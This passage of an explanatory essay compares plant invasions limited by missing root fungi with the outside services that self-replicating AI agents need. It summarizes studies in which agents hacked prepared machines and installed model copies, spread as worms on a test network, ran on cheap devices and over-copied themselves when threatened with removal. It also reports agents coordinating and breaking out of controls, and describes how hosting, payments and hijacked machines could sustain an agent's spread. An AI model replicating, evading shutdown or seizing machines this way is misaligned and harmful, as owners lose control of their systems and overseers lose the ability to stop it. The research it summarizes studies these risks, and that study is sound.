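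Naturalized plants showed the reverse pattern, with a larger share having root fungi on islands than on the mainland. In a 2021 follow-up, Delavaux and colleagues found that the natural barrier had affected plants with arbuscular fungi the most. Yet these plants made up a larger share of naturalized species than of native ones, and the gap was larger on more isolated islands and where people used the land more intensively. The researchers think people removed the barrier by bringing in fungi along with plants and soil.

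That explanation is plausible and fits the history of pine planting, but the data do not show which fungi arrived or when. People also choose which plants to introduce. If most garden and crop plants are species that partner with arbuscular fungi, many naturalized species would be too, even if no fungi came with them. The evidence from native plants that missing fungi can limit colonization is therefore stronger than the evidence from naturalized plants that people overcame that limit.

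Nitrogen-fixing plants are also relatively scarce in native island floras, according to *Mutualists limit plant establishment to islands*. An introduced nitrogen-fixing plant may struggle to find bacteria at first, but if it finds them or brings its own, it could have an advantage in poor soil because few native plants fix nitrogen. Nobody had tested whether this scarcity makes nitrogen-fixing plants better invaders on islands.

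In *Facultative mycorrhizal associations promote plant naturalization worldwide*, Pyšek, Guo and colleagues (2019) studied naturalized plants in more than 840 mainland and island regions. Species that can live with or without arbuscular fungi had an advantage, while species that never form the partnership generally did worse. Having root fungi was linked both to becoming naturalized and to naturalizing over a larger area.

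Moyano, Dickie and colleagues (2020), in *Patterns of plant naturalization*, found a similar order among 1,981 species from Europe and Asia. On mainlands, facultative species, which only sometimes have root fungi, had naturalized in the most regions, followed by species that always have the fungi and then by those that never do.

In both studies, the species that need no fungi did worst. They should have done best if a lack of fungi often stopped introduced plants, so the result suggests that most plants with arbuscular fungi find them on the mainland. A milder shortage would still give facultative species an advantage over those that always have fungi, as both studies found. In the model, raising e helps a plant most where p is low.

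The facultative result is less certain, however. Botanists are more likely to class common, well-studied species as facultative, so a species' success abroad could partly explain why it was classed that way. In the worldwide comparison of vegetation plots, facultative species were also scarcer among non-native plants than among natives. Both results could be correct, because the first counts the regions where a species has established and the second records what grows in small plots. Neither method directly measures whether a plant lacked a fungus.

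Dickie and colleagues describe the evidence that missing partners generally limit plant invasions as equivocal. They cite a meta-analysis of 67 studies by Bunn and colleagues, in which arbuscular fungi colonized the roots of invasive plants as much as those of natives. A severe shortage of these fungi is therefore unlikely for the plants in those studies, though fungi can colonize roots without helping the plant much.

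Ectomycorrhizal plants are too few to affect these global averages much, so the averages are compatible with the pine failures. The limit has probably become less common for these trees over time. Vlk and colleagues found 130 introduced ectomycorrhizal fungi on the roots of introduced plants, while an earlier list based mainly on mushrooms had 224. Only 56 were on both lists, so together they contain almost 300. A standard method for estimating a total from two overlapping lists would give about 520. That is probably too high, because root samples and mushroom surveys tend to find different fungi, but it suggests that many introductions remain unrecorded.

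Species suited to young trees on open ground, including species of *Suillus* and *Rhizopogon*, are also overrepresented among the fungi that people have moved. A pine planted in the Southern Hemisphere today is therefore much more likely to encounter a useful fungus than one planted in 1900. A survey made now would underestimate how often the fungi were missing in 1900.

### The introductions that left no record

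All these comparisons include only plants that established somewhere outside their native range. Most introductions fail, as Zenni and Nuñez emphasized in a 2013 review, and few people record the failures except for crops and forestry trees. A garden plant that dies without producing seedlings rarely appears in a database, and hardly anyone checks its roots for a fungal partner.

Suppose that 100 species arrive in a region and 60 die out. Lack of a partner could have caused six of those losses or 30, and the same 40 species could survive in both cases. Researchers therefore can't work out how often a missing partner stops an introduction by studying only the survivors, however many they study. Dickie and colleagues likewise warn that joint invasions by plants and fungi may seem common partly because researchers study successful invasions.

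Comparing groups, such as legumes that form nodules and legumes that don't, avoids some of this problem, but only if people introduced both groups equally often. Checking that would require the missing records of failed introductions.

Old forestry trials may offer the best way to estimate how often a missing partner blocks spread. Zenni and colleagues describe trials in which foresters planted seed from known places side by side to see which grew best. Many of these trials have lasted for decades, and some trees have spread beyond the plots. Because the foresters recorded what they planted, researchers can search the plots and their surroundings and count the failures as well as the successes. Where dead or stunted trees lacked fungi, researchers could replant the same seed with and without added fungi. The estimate would apply mainly to trees that foresters thought worth growing, and it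 would be too low if it included trials where fungi had been added to the nursery soil.

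## What a self-replicating AI agent needs from outside itself

An AI agent's files are easy to copy, but the copy can't do anything without a computer to run on and a model to do its reasoning. What it needs from people depends mainly on whether the model is copied too.

### Two kinds of replicating agent

Some agents run on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Such an agent can copy everything, including the weights, so the copy can reason without help from an AI company. The drawback is the model's size. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-weight Qwen model with 122 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). Its files take up about 119 GB, and it ran on two H100s, which are powerful data-centre chips (GPUs).

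Other agents use a closed model, which a company runs on its own servers and rents out over the internet. These agents copy only their scaffold, instructions and memory. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They gave each weight-copying agent four GPUs, while the closed-model agents needed none.

A hosted-model agent can copy itself quickly and run on an ordinary computer, but every copy depends on the company that hosts the model. If the company closes an account that the copies share, they all stop at once unless they can switch to another model, which may be possible. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that a security lab saw agents change their underlying model without being told to. An agent that can do this still needs a company to host a model, but not any particular one,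 much as a generalist plant can lose one pollinator and use another.

The two kinds can also mix. An agent that runs on a closed model can't access that model's weights, but it can install an open-weight model on a new machine and pass on its instructions. A weight-copying agent can spread to a machine too weak to run its model if the copy there sends its questions to a stronger machine. Researchers have tested both arrangements.

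### What each kind needs

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described the danger of self-replicating agents in November 2024 in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. Air and colleagues credit it with defining autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Autonomous replication has since become less prominent in AI companies' safety policies. Anthropic at first listed it among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but removed it in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

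As with plants, agents spread only if each one leaves more than one working copy on average. The two kinds of agent need different things to do that:

| Need | Weight-copying agent | Hosted-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, from its own machine or a public download | A company that answers its requests |
| Computing power | GPUs, or many weaker devices working together | An ordinary computer |
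| Accounts | One for each rented machine or group of machines | One for the model, and others for rented machines |
| Money | Rent for GPUs | Fees for using the model, and a smaller rent |
| Scaffold | Its own program, plus software to run the model | Its own program |
| Network access | To reach new machines and carry out most tasks | All the time, because the model is elsewhere |
| Human help | Someone to start it, and perhaps to open accounts | The same |

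A weight-copying agent can manage with either money or a supply of poorly protected machines. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, and for one A100, an older GPU that can run smaller models, at $1 to $2. A copy that rents an A100 around the clock therefore has to earn or steal $24 to $48 a day, and twice that to keep a second copy running. An agent that takes over somebody else's machine needs no money or account for it, but loses the machine if the owner notices and shuts the agent out.

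Human help is the hardest need to assess because researchers start the agent and set its goal. Their tests can show that an agent kept going without people for hours or days, but not that it could have started without them.

### Tests of separate skills

RepliBench, introduced by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, setting up a copy on new computers and keeping the copy running. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

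That score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 7% of single attempts would score about 50%. RepliBench also tests each skill separately, so an agent that fails to obtain a computer in one task can still have one in the next. Outside the test, a failure at any stage can end the attempt. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four only 13% of the time.

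AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives RepliBench results for the five best models in the third quarter of 2025. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to copy themselves onto machines and keep access to them. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate or would try to without instructions. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, although the measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

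Another 2025 test, by Pan and colleagues, covered the whole copying process but made it easier by giving an agent direct access to the destination computer. Running on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, the agent set up a working copy of itself in 70% of attempts. A fairly small model could therefore install itself on a machine that somebody had already provided.

### Copying without an instruction to copy

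Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents would copy themselves if nobody mentioned copying. They put 21 agents in a simulated workplace, counting three models twice because they were tested with extended reasoning on and off. Each agent ran an online service on a cluster, a group of computers whose software can start or stop copies of a program on request. In one task, too many requests were arriving, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. Three copies were enough to do this. In the other, an automated process kept removing the agent's copies, and the agent had to keep the service available. Each agent attempted each task ten times.

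In the overload task, 18 of the 21 agents made at least one extra copy in some of their trials. Claude Sonnet 4 always stopped at three copies, while Qwen2.5-72B exceeded three every time. When threatened with removal, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine trials out of ten, and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash made an average of nine per trial. The intended solution was to set up a separate group of copies that the removal process would not touch. Only seven agents ever did this, and the most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did it in seven trials out of ten.

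Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that more than half of the agents showed a "pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". In the overload task, 14 agents made too many copies at least once, but only six did so in more than half of their trials. In the removal task, the figures were 11 and seven. Starting more copies is the normal way to relieve an overloaded service, so a fourth or fifth copy may be wasteful without being an attempt to spread.

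The researchers repeated the overload task with four of the agents, this time forbidding them to use the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two of ten trials, down from nine without the ban. When the researchers also threatened it with shutdown if it failed, it copied itself in three. A difference of one trial is very weak evidence that the threat mattered. Of the Claude models, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, according to the figures from Zhang and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial, though never too many, which contradicts their statement that the Claude models obeyed the ban completely.

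The experimenters supplied nearly everything in this study: the computers, permission to start programs on them, an operating manual, and either the weights or a connection to a hosted model. The agent only had to work out that copies would help and give the right commands. Some agents still failed. GPT-4o tried to expand a service that did not exist, and Qwen3-8B expanded the wrong one. The study provides useful evidence that an agent with generous permissions may make more copies than its owner wants, but almost none about whether an agent could find computers or pay for a model by itself.

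Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present the removal task as a new experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, but their results cover the same 21 agents and match the earlier figures exactly, so they are not an independent test. The models date from 2024 to mid-2025, although they used newer ones, such as GPT-5.2, elsewhere in the report.

They do include records of what some agents did. One repeatedly raised its number of copies to nine in the group that the automated process was shrinking, and never tried a new group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet successfully set up a new group, but mistook the old group's continuing decline for a sign of failure and created another. At least some of the excess copying therefore came from confusion about whether the job was done.

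### Taking over a named machine

Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, tested whether an agent could take control of a computer it had no permission to use and install a working copy there. They told the agent to do this, named the target, supplied the scaffold, and made sure the target had suitable GPUs and enough disk space. Each target had one simple weakness and none of the extra defences a company would normally have. The agent had to find the weakness, gain control, transfer the weights and get the model running.

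Some models refused to take part in many of the runs. The headline success rates exclude those refusals:

| Model | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
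| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

The figures without refusals better show what an open-weight model could do if misused, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Refusals protect closed models better, though Air and colleagues call that protection fragile too.

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of copying themselves. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well a strong closed model can start a line of weaker agents. Those agents would have to continue the line with Qwen's abilities.

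The researchers tested whether the process could continue by starting new runs from copies that earlier agents had set up. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts on a second target and 6% on a third. At 9%, a copy would need an average of about 11 attempts to produce another. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts also took up to an hour, a copy could produce about two more a day, as long as it kept finding targets as weak as these.

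In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no instruction after the first. The researchers had prepared each machine and directed the agent to the next one, and they stopped it after this run. A chain can therefore cross several real machines without human help along the way, but one successful run isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

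In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from its own machine. In some, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, though nobody had suggested this. The website was convenient but not necessary.

Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a test would probably be finding machines with suitable GPUs that are reachable over the internet and insecure enough to take over. They did not test that step or require the agent to earn money or open accounts. Their experiment is strong evidence that current models can install working copies of an open-weight model, but much weaker evidence that such copies could spread across the internet.

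### Finding targets on a closed network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent find its own targets, but only within an isolated network of 33 machines. The network included servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, and the researchers gave the machines common security weaknesses. They ran the test 15 times for seven days each, with no human involvement after the start. On average, the agent gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

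The agent also had to find its own computing power. When it captured a machine with a GPU, it installed the open-weight model there. Copies on weaker machines used that model remotely, so even a small device could host a copy. Guan and colleagues point out that no single machine controls such a network. That holds only while the agent has several GPU machines, because if it had only one, switching that machine off would leave every weaker copy without a model.

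The researchers supplied the first machine, the model, and a scaffold built for the purpose. They argue that small models failed in earlier tests mainly because they lacked specialist knowledge, and their scaffold gives the model relevant information as it works. The scaffold may have contributed a lot to the result. It is easy to copy, but skilled people had to write it, and the team is restricting access to it. The agent also used security notices published after the model was trained, so its success depended partly on new information from outside.

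The researchers chose the machines' weaknesses, so the agent would not necessarily compromise 62% of the machines at an ordinary company. They also avoided features that would help the agent hide, so alert defenders might have found it sooner. But the test removes one of the main doubts about Palisade's result by showing that an agent running on a single-GPU open-weight model can find its next machine without being given a name to start from, at least on a small network with many vulnerable machines.

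### Could cheap devices replace GPUs?

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which reports three main results on whether an agent could do without data-centre GPUs.

A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Ordinary malicious software cannot adapt its own installation, so unfamiliar hardware often stops it.

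Second, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. 虎嗅网's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, prices each box at $55 and estimates that setting up one new copy at that speed would take 71 to 150 hours. Two million boxes would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 GPUs.

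The third experiment used eight cloud machines that imitated small Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, directed the copying. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. Notes passed from one generation to the next raised the success rate for setting up a model from 45% to as high as 84%, according to the same report.

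The researchers supplied a great deal here too. The devices accepted connections without a login, and the researchers had prepared the first device. The devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server and installed a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on them.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). He has a point about self-replication, because the model directing the copying never moved to the devices. Switching off its server would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman had disclosed this arrangement and describe the success rate as an upper bound because the devices were unprotected.

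The results still weaken the case that a weight-copying agent needs GPUs. The TV boxes show that cheap hardware can run a medium-sized model, though extremely slowly. It is less clear whether a model of that size could manage the whole process. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. They expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate, but call this a rough estimate. It is based on a general index of model ability, which does not directly measure success at copying.

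### How good are the models an agent can carry?

A weight-copying agent can only be as capable as the weights it can obtain, which usually means an open-weight model. In the test by Air and colleagues, the most successful open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released only two months before the results came out. Excluding refusals, it did better than Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which succeeded in 16% of runs, but much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The comparison is rough because the closed models had to install the larger Qwen model, while Qwen3.6-27B only had to move its own smaller files.

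Replicating agents could therefore get a capable model even if the weights of closed models stay secret. But the largest open-weight models are probably too big for most machines that an agent could reach. Kimi-K2, which Liu and colleagues list, is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot with a trillion parameters, about eight times as many as the Qwen model that ran on two H100s. An agent limited to one GPU must use a smaller model, which will usually be less capable.

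Small models are improving too. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.5-35B took control of the target in 36% of runs but never produced a working copy in 25 attempts. Its successor, with the same number of parameters, took control in 81% of runs and produced four working copies in 31 attempts. Chance could explain the difference in working copies, but probably not the difference in control.

### Reports from outside the tests

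There is little evidence that agents have copied themselves outside a test. Zhang and colleagues mention a misconfigured agent that kept adding copies without limit on a user's cluster, but they give no details. If the account is accurate, the user had already supplied the computers and the permission to use them, as the researchers did in their overload task.

*The Movie We Can't Make* (Herbst, 2026), a commentary, describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had started 1,200 instances of one model for an internal evaluation. The instances discovered that they could communicate, and they set up a system of ranks and approvals. Such coordination could help agents replicate, but the number of instances is not evidence that any of them had made a copy, because OpenAI had started them all itself.

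The lack of clear reports is better evidence against a large population of replicating agents than against a small one. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organizations to detect an intrusion, and a few copies on rented machines might attract no attention. A large population would be easier to notice, because weight-copying agents move very large files and keep GPUs busy, and hosted-model agents send all their requests through a company's servers.

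## Whether AI agents would wait for missing services as plants wait for partners

Pines failed in Puerto Rico for more than twenty years, until foresters supplied a fungus. If AI agents depend on outside services in the same way, they might also fail to spread until somebody supplies what is missing. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A replicating agent needs services from outside itself.
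2. Some of these services are scarce or do not exist yet.
3. Agents cannot readily replace them.
4. Agents will therefore not spread until those services appear.

The first premise is true of every agent that researchers have tested, but it proves little by itself. Agents need electricity as plants need sunlight, and neither need limits spread where the supply is plentiful. The argument works only if the second and third premises are true of the same service, so that it is both scarce and impossible to replace. The weights of the best closed models are scarce, for example, but an agent can use an open-weight model instead, whereas electricity has no substitute but is already available to every running computer.

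### Four ways around a missing service

AI agents have rough equivalents of four ways that plants can avoid a shortage of partners. A plant may need no partner, use one that lives almost everywhere, form a new partnership with a local species, or spread with a partner from its native range.

An agent can carry part of what it needs. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, discusses agents that run on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model work on long tasks. The text files that distinguish one of these agents from another take up about 50 KB, while the Qwen model that Palisade's agents installed is more than two million times larger.

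No AI agent carries its own computer or power supply, so complete independence isn't possible for now. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, warns of future machines that gather energy from their surroundings and reproduce, and thinks they could become invasive long before they were very intelligent. Hossaini proposes engineering standards that forbid machines to harvest energy directly, to keep them dependent on an outside supply as a plant depends on an obligate partner.

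Other services are available almost everywhere. *Personality Self-Replicators* names several companies that offer free servers big enough for a hosted-model agent.

An agent can also use people and ordinary services in new ways. In the essay's invented example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself, and while she sleeps, the agent uses her account with a hosting company to rent a server and start the copy. The company thinks it is serving Alice. Agents might also earn money from online work, run scams or use a payment card their owner has given them.

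Finally, people are building services specifically for agents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that hold cryptocurrency wallets and pay for other companies' software. New technical standards support this, including the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and x402 for payments.

An agent that can use many services may still rely mostly on one. Santolamazza-Carbone, Durán-Otero and Calviño-Cancela (2019), in *Context dependency, co-introductions, novel mutualisms, and host shifts*, found 26 fungi on the roots of Tasmanian blue gums in Spain. At least 16 were new partners for the tree and only three were Australian. Yet one of the Australian fungi was the most important partner in three of the four habitats studied, and tied for most important in the fourth. Agents might likewise be able to use dozens of hosting companies while most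 copies end up with the one that checks its customers least.

| Need | Main way to get it | Possible substitutes | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and memory | Carry them | Other free agent programs | Not once the agent has a copy |
| Open weights | Carry or download them | Other open models, or a hosted one | Not once the agent has a copy |
| Hosted model | Buy access, or use someone else's | Another company, or open weights | Yes |
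| Ordinary server | Rent one, or use a free one | Other hosts, or a hijacked machine | Yes |
| GPUs | Rent or hijack them | Many weak devices, very slowly | Yes, if rented |
| Money | Online work, scams or an owner's funds | Stolen computing power | In part |
| Accounts | Use an owner's, or open new ones | Services that require none | Yes |

An agent needs a model and a machine at the same time, plus either money or a way to use the machine without paying. It often has several options for each, so losing one hosting company is much less serious than losing all hosting.

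### Which services are scarce?

Every basic service already exists in some form. The closest equivalent to a missing partner may be a host that nobody can shut down. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes Moltbunker, a project that promises a network where agents could run and copy themselves with no central company in control. According to the essay, Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but somebody could plausibly build a working version within about a year.

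Agents do not need such a host to make a copy. Their population needs one to grow only if ordinary hosts remove copies quickly. Suppose a copy takes three days to earn the rent for another. If ordinary hosts find and remove most copies within two days, the population shrinks, but a host that never removes copies could allow it to grow. If ordinary hosts take a year to notice copies, such a host makes little difference.

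Capable models seemed scarcer in March 2026, when the essay appeared. It argued that only the most advanced models could keep an agent working over long periods, so the few companies selling them had a good deal of control. Palisade's results with open-weight models have since weakened that argument, though those agents did not have to support themselves for months.

Income could be the tightest limit for agents that obey the law. According to the essay, many attempts to make agents pay for themselves fail and some succeed, though hype makes the successes hard to verify. Copies of one agent would also compete for the same jobs, so the available work might support ten copies but not a thousand.

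### Could agents replace what they lack?

Plants can become less dependent on their partners. St John's wort relies less on root fungi in its invaded range than in its native range, according to *Advancing the science of microbial symbiosis to support invasive species management*. A plant population needs generations to change in this way, while an AI agent might do it by rewriting its own program.

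Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model could predict which functions it lacks for survival and copying, then find code that supplies them and add it. This is most plausible when the missing function is software. An agent could write a program to manage its copies or switch between hosts, but it could not make a GPU by writing code. It would have to find one or use weaker hardware.

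Nobody has shown that an agent can build a hosting service that would be hard to shut down. *Personality Self-Replicators* proposes one test of this and another of whether an agent can open an account on such a service, pay for it and keep itself running there for a week. The first test would bear directly on the third premise. If agents passed it, the absence of a working Moltbunker would no longer offer much protection.

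Unlike plants, a population of agents can also grow by recruiting agents that are already running, as *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) points out. The recruits come with computers and model access that somebody else has already paid for. A group could therefore expand without solving most of the problems of copying itself, although it would lose recruits whenever their owners noticed.

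On balance, the third premise is weak for software, because people can quickly create a missing program, and fairly strong for hardware. The second is nearly the reverse, because computers are already common. Few services are therefore both missing and irreplaceable, so the argument does not support the general claim that agents will have to wait. Waiting is more plausible for some kinds of agent, such as one that needs a very large model and cannot get the money or machines to run it.

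### People who sell the missing service

Agents most resemble plants in that people have their own reasons to supply what they lack. Foresters moved pine fungi around the world because they wanted timber, and this helped pines invade New Zealand. People now have commercial reasons to provide the services that agents need.

In February 2026, Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, described Conway Cloud, which sells servers and model access to agents. Customers pay in a cryptocurrency tied to the value of ordinary money, and need no account, identity check or human to register them. Conway also publishes a free agent template called Automaton. The agent checks its wallet, spends less when the balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero.

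Automaton's creator, who goes by Sigil, says it replicates itself and needs no human operator, and describes its spending rule this way, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Sigil later reported buying more servers because Conway Cloud was expanding. Sigil advertises self-replication as a feature, whereas most foresters wanted their trees to stay in the plantation.

Plants and their partners can face what Zenni and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem, in which neither can spread until the other has arrived. Self-replicating AI agents may avoid this problem because ordinary agents, working for people who supervise them, already need servers, tools and payments. Revenue from those agents can support the services before self-replicating agents exist to pay for them, much as other food supports O'ahu's introduced birds before a particular shrub arrives.

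Conway Cloud does not show that agents had been waiting for a partner. There was no clear record of agents trying and failing to spread for lack of such a service before it opened, or of them multiplying afterward. Easy access to hosting was not enough to produce an obvious invasion, perhaps because the service was too small or too few agents could earn enough to use it.

### Where agents and plants differ

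The most important difference in people's favour is that a company can decide to stop serving AI agents, while a fungus cannot decide to stop working with pines. The company can close an account, block a pattern of requests or switch off a server, and it can do so for every copy it identifies.

A copied agent can start with its parent's password and a list of hosts that accepted earlier copies, whereas a pine seed has to find a fungus wherever it lands, even if its parent was well supplied. The notes that helped later generations on the simulated Android devices were a similar inheritance. So the first agent may have great trouble finding a service that its descendants can use immediately.

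The same inheritance means the copies can all fail together. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that earn resources to fund more systems but share weights, data, hardware or infrastructure. The failure of a shared component affects all of them at once, and they must be restored before they can reproduce again. Agents that all inherited the same lax host would stop together if it closed, unless they had prepared an alternative.

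Agents could also multiply much faster once they had what they needed. For a tree with a 20-year generation, ten generations take 200 years. In Palisade's tests, a successful replication took up to an hour, so ten in a row could take less than half a day. A real population would be slower, since it would have to find machines and money each time. Still, people might not get decades of warning, as they did with escaped pines.

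A fig tree can live for many years without the wasp that pollinates it, but an agent that cannot pay for a server stops running. Its files can survive in storage, as fungal spores do in soil, but a person or another program has to start it again.

Also, not all of these services are partners in the biological sense. The label fits a host that receives rent fairly well, because the host gains from the agent. The owner of a hijacked computer only loses, so that relationship is closer to parasitism. Electricity is a resource, like the phosphorus in soil.

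Agents that pay for hosting could increase its supply, as pines increase the supply of their fungi. Sigil's purchase of more servers suggests this can happen. But agents that break into computers would tend to use up the easy targets, because owners fix the weaknesses or disconnect the machines. The delayed, accelerating spread of pines is therefore a better model for agents that pay than for those that break in.

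### Writers who treat AI as an ecological population

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, likened dangerous AI agents to an invasive species in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He made the comparison in a table that contrasts an evolutionary view of AI risk with the idea of a single AI escaping from a laboratory. He mainly argues that natural selection will act on competing AI systems and favour traits that are bad for people. His argument concerns how the systems would change and does not depend on their lacking a partner.

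In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone choosing. They think current trends could soon produce systems capable of the second. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main recommendation is that people keep complete, centralized control over the reproduction of AI.

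The experts' argument in TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* is less like the plant comparison than the headline suggests. The article's examples are bacteria that resist antibiotics and pests that resist pesticides, which evolved in response to attempts to kill them. A pine doesn't need to evolve to spread once its partner fungus arrives.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to use in regulation as it stands. They want a repeatable assessment of when a system has become capable enough of evolving to need controls. A service provider with one agent on its servers, for example, cannot easily tell whether that agent is the start of an ecosystem.

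*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which is listed among RAND's external publications, uses ecology differently. It derives three indicators of risk from models of populations and ecosystems, and proposes that such indicators can help people assess applications of AI. This is a proposal about measurement, not a forecast that agents will spread like pines.

*The Next Ecology*, an essay from mid-2026, makes a forecast but mixes it with two recent events. In the first, the US government suspended access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable and Mythos, from 12 to 30 June, and delayed the public release of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6. In the second, OpenAI agents broke out of the company's controls and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Crawley and Tanaka add that the agents used a message board inside OpenAI's systems to share weaknesses and coordinate.

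These events show that agents can break into real systems and recruit one another, and that a government can cut off a hosted model, but they are not evidence of a self-replicating population. That part of *The Next Ecology* is a scenario that draws on an answer from the forecasting service FutureSearch, which considered such a threat plausible by late 2027. *The Next Ecology* predicts that weights will copy themselves by the end of that year.

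The essay comes close to arguing that AI agents are waiting for a missing service. It says the best open-weight models are already capable enough to be dangerous, but agents can't yet afford the hardware to run them. On this view, the missing service is cheap computing. Yet the tests on one or two GPUs suggest that a weaker agent could start spreading before the strongest open models became affordable to run. Expensive hardware may therefore limit how capable the first replicators are without preventing replication.

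### A threshold that is not a missing partner

Crawley and Tanaka's model suggests another reason why agents might fail to spread at first and then spread rapidly. Suppose each agent's attempt to add more agents succeeds with probability q, each success adds κ agents on average, and a share μ of the population disappears during the same period. If the agents work alone, the population grows when κq is greater than μ, regardless of its size. This condition is close to the rule for plants.

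If the agents cooperate, their chance of success can rise with their number. In one example, 16 agents working together succeed in 10% of attempts but need 20% to offset their losses. Each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by about 2.4%, so a group of about 463 reaches the threshold and begins to grow, although no individual agent has become more capable.

This is an Allee effect, because the agents had the outside services they needed but were too few in number. A sudden increase in their numbers after years of failure would therefore not prove that a missing service had just arrived.

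Crawley and Tanaka chose these numbers to illustrate the model. They assume that one success lets every member of the group add new agents. If a success gave access to only a fixed number of machines, a larger group would gain less per member, and the threshold might disappear. They also assume that computing power and accounts do not run out, so the model omits the shortages that the waiting argument depends on.

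The model does give a reason to question safety tests on small groups of agents, because a small group's failure to spread is weak evidence about a group hundreds of times larger. According to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published tests of groups on cybersecurity tasks used at most 16.

### Does dependence on people break the comparison?

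The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that AI is domesticated because people build the systems, choose which ones to keep and can retrain those that misbehave. Some worry that thousands of users and companies now make these choices. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that medieval farmers also bred crops without central control, and the crops still served human purposes. Quillette published a version of the argument as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

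Boudry also compares self-replicating AI with computer viruses and worms. These have copied themselves since the 1980s and have billions of machines to attack, but Boudry notes that they have not taken over the internet. An escaped AI would face the same security industry, and would find it harder to hide if it needed a lot of computing power.

The comparison can still hold if AI agents depend on people, because many plant invasions did too. Prickly acacia spread in Queensland with graziers' cattle. The graziers could have removed the cattle, but the animals were valuable and the invasion was not the graziers' main concern. Hosting companies could be in a similar position if most of their agent customers are harmless and profitable.

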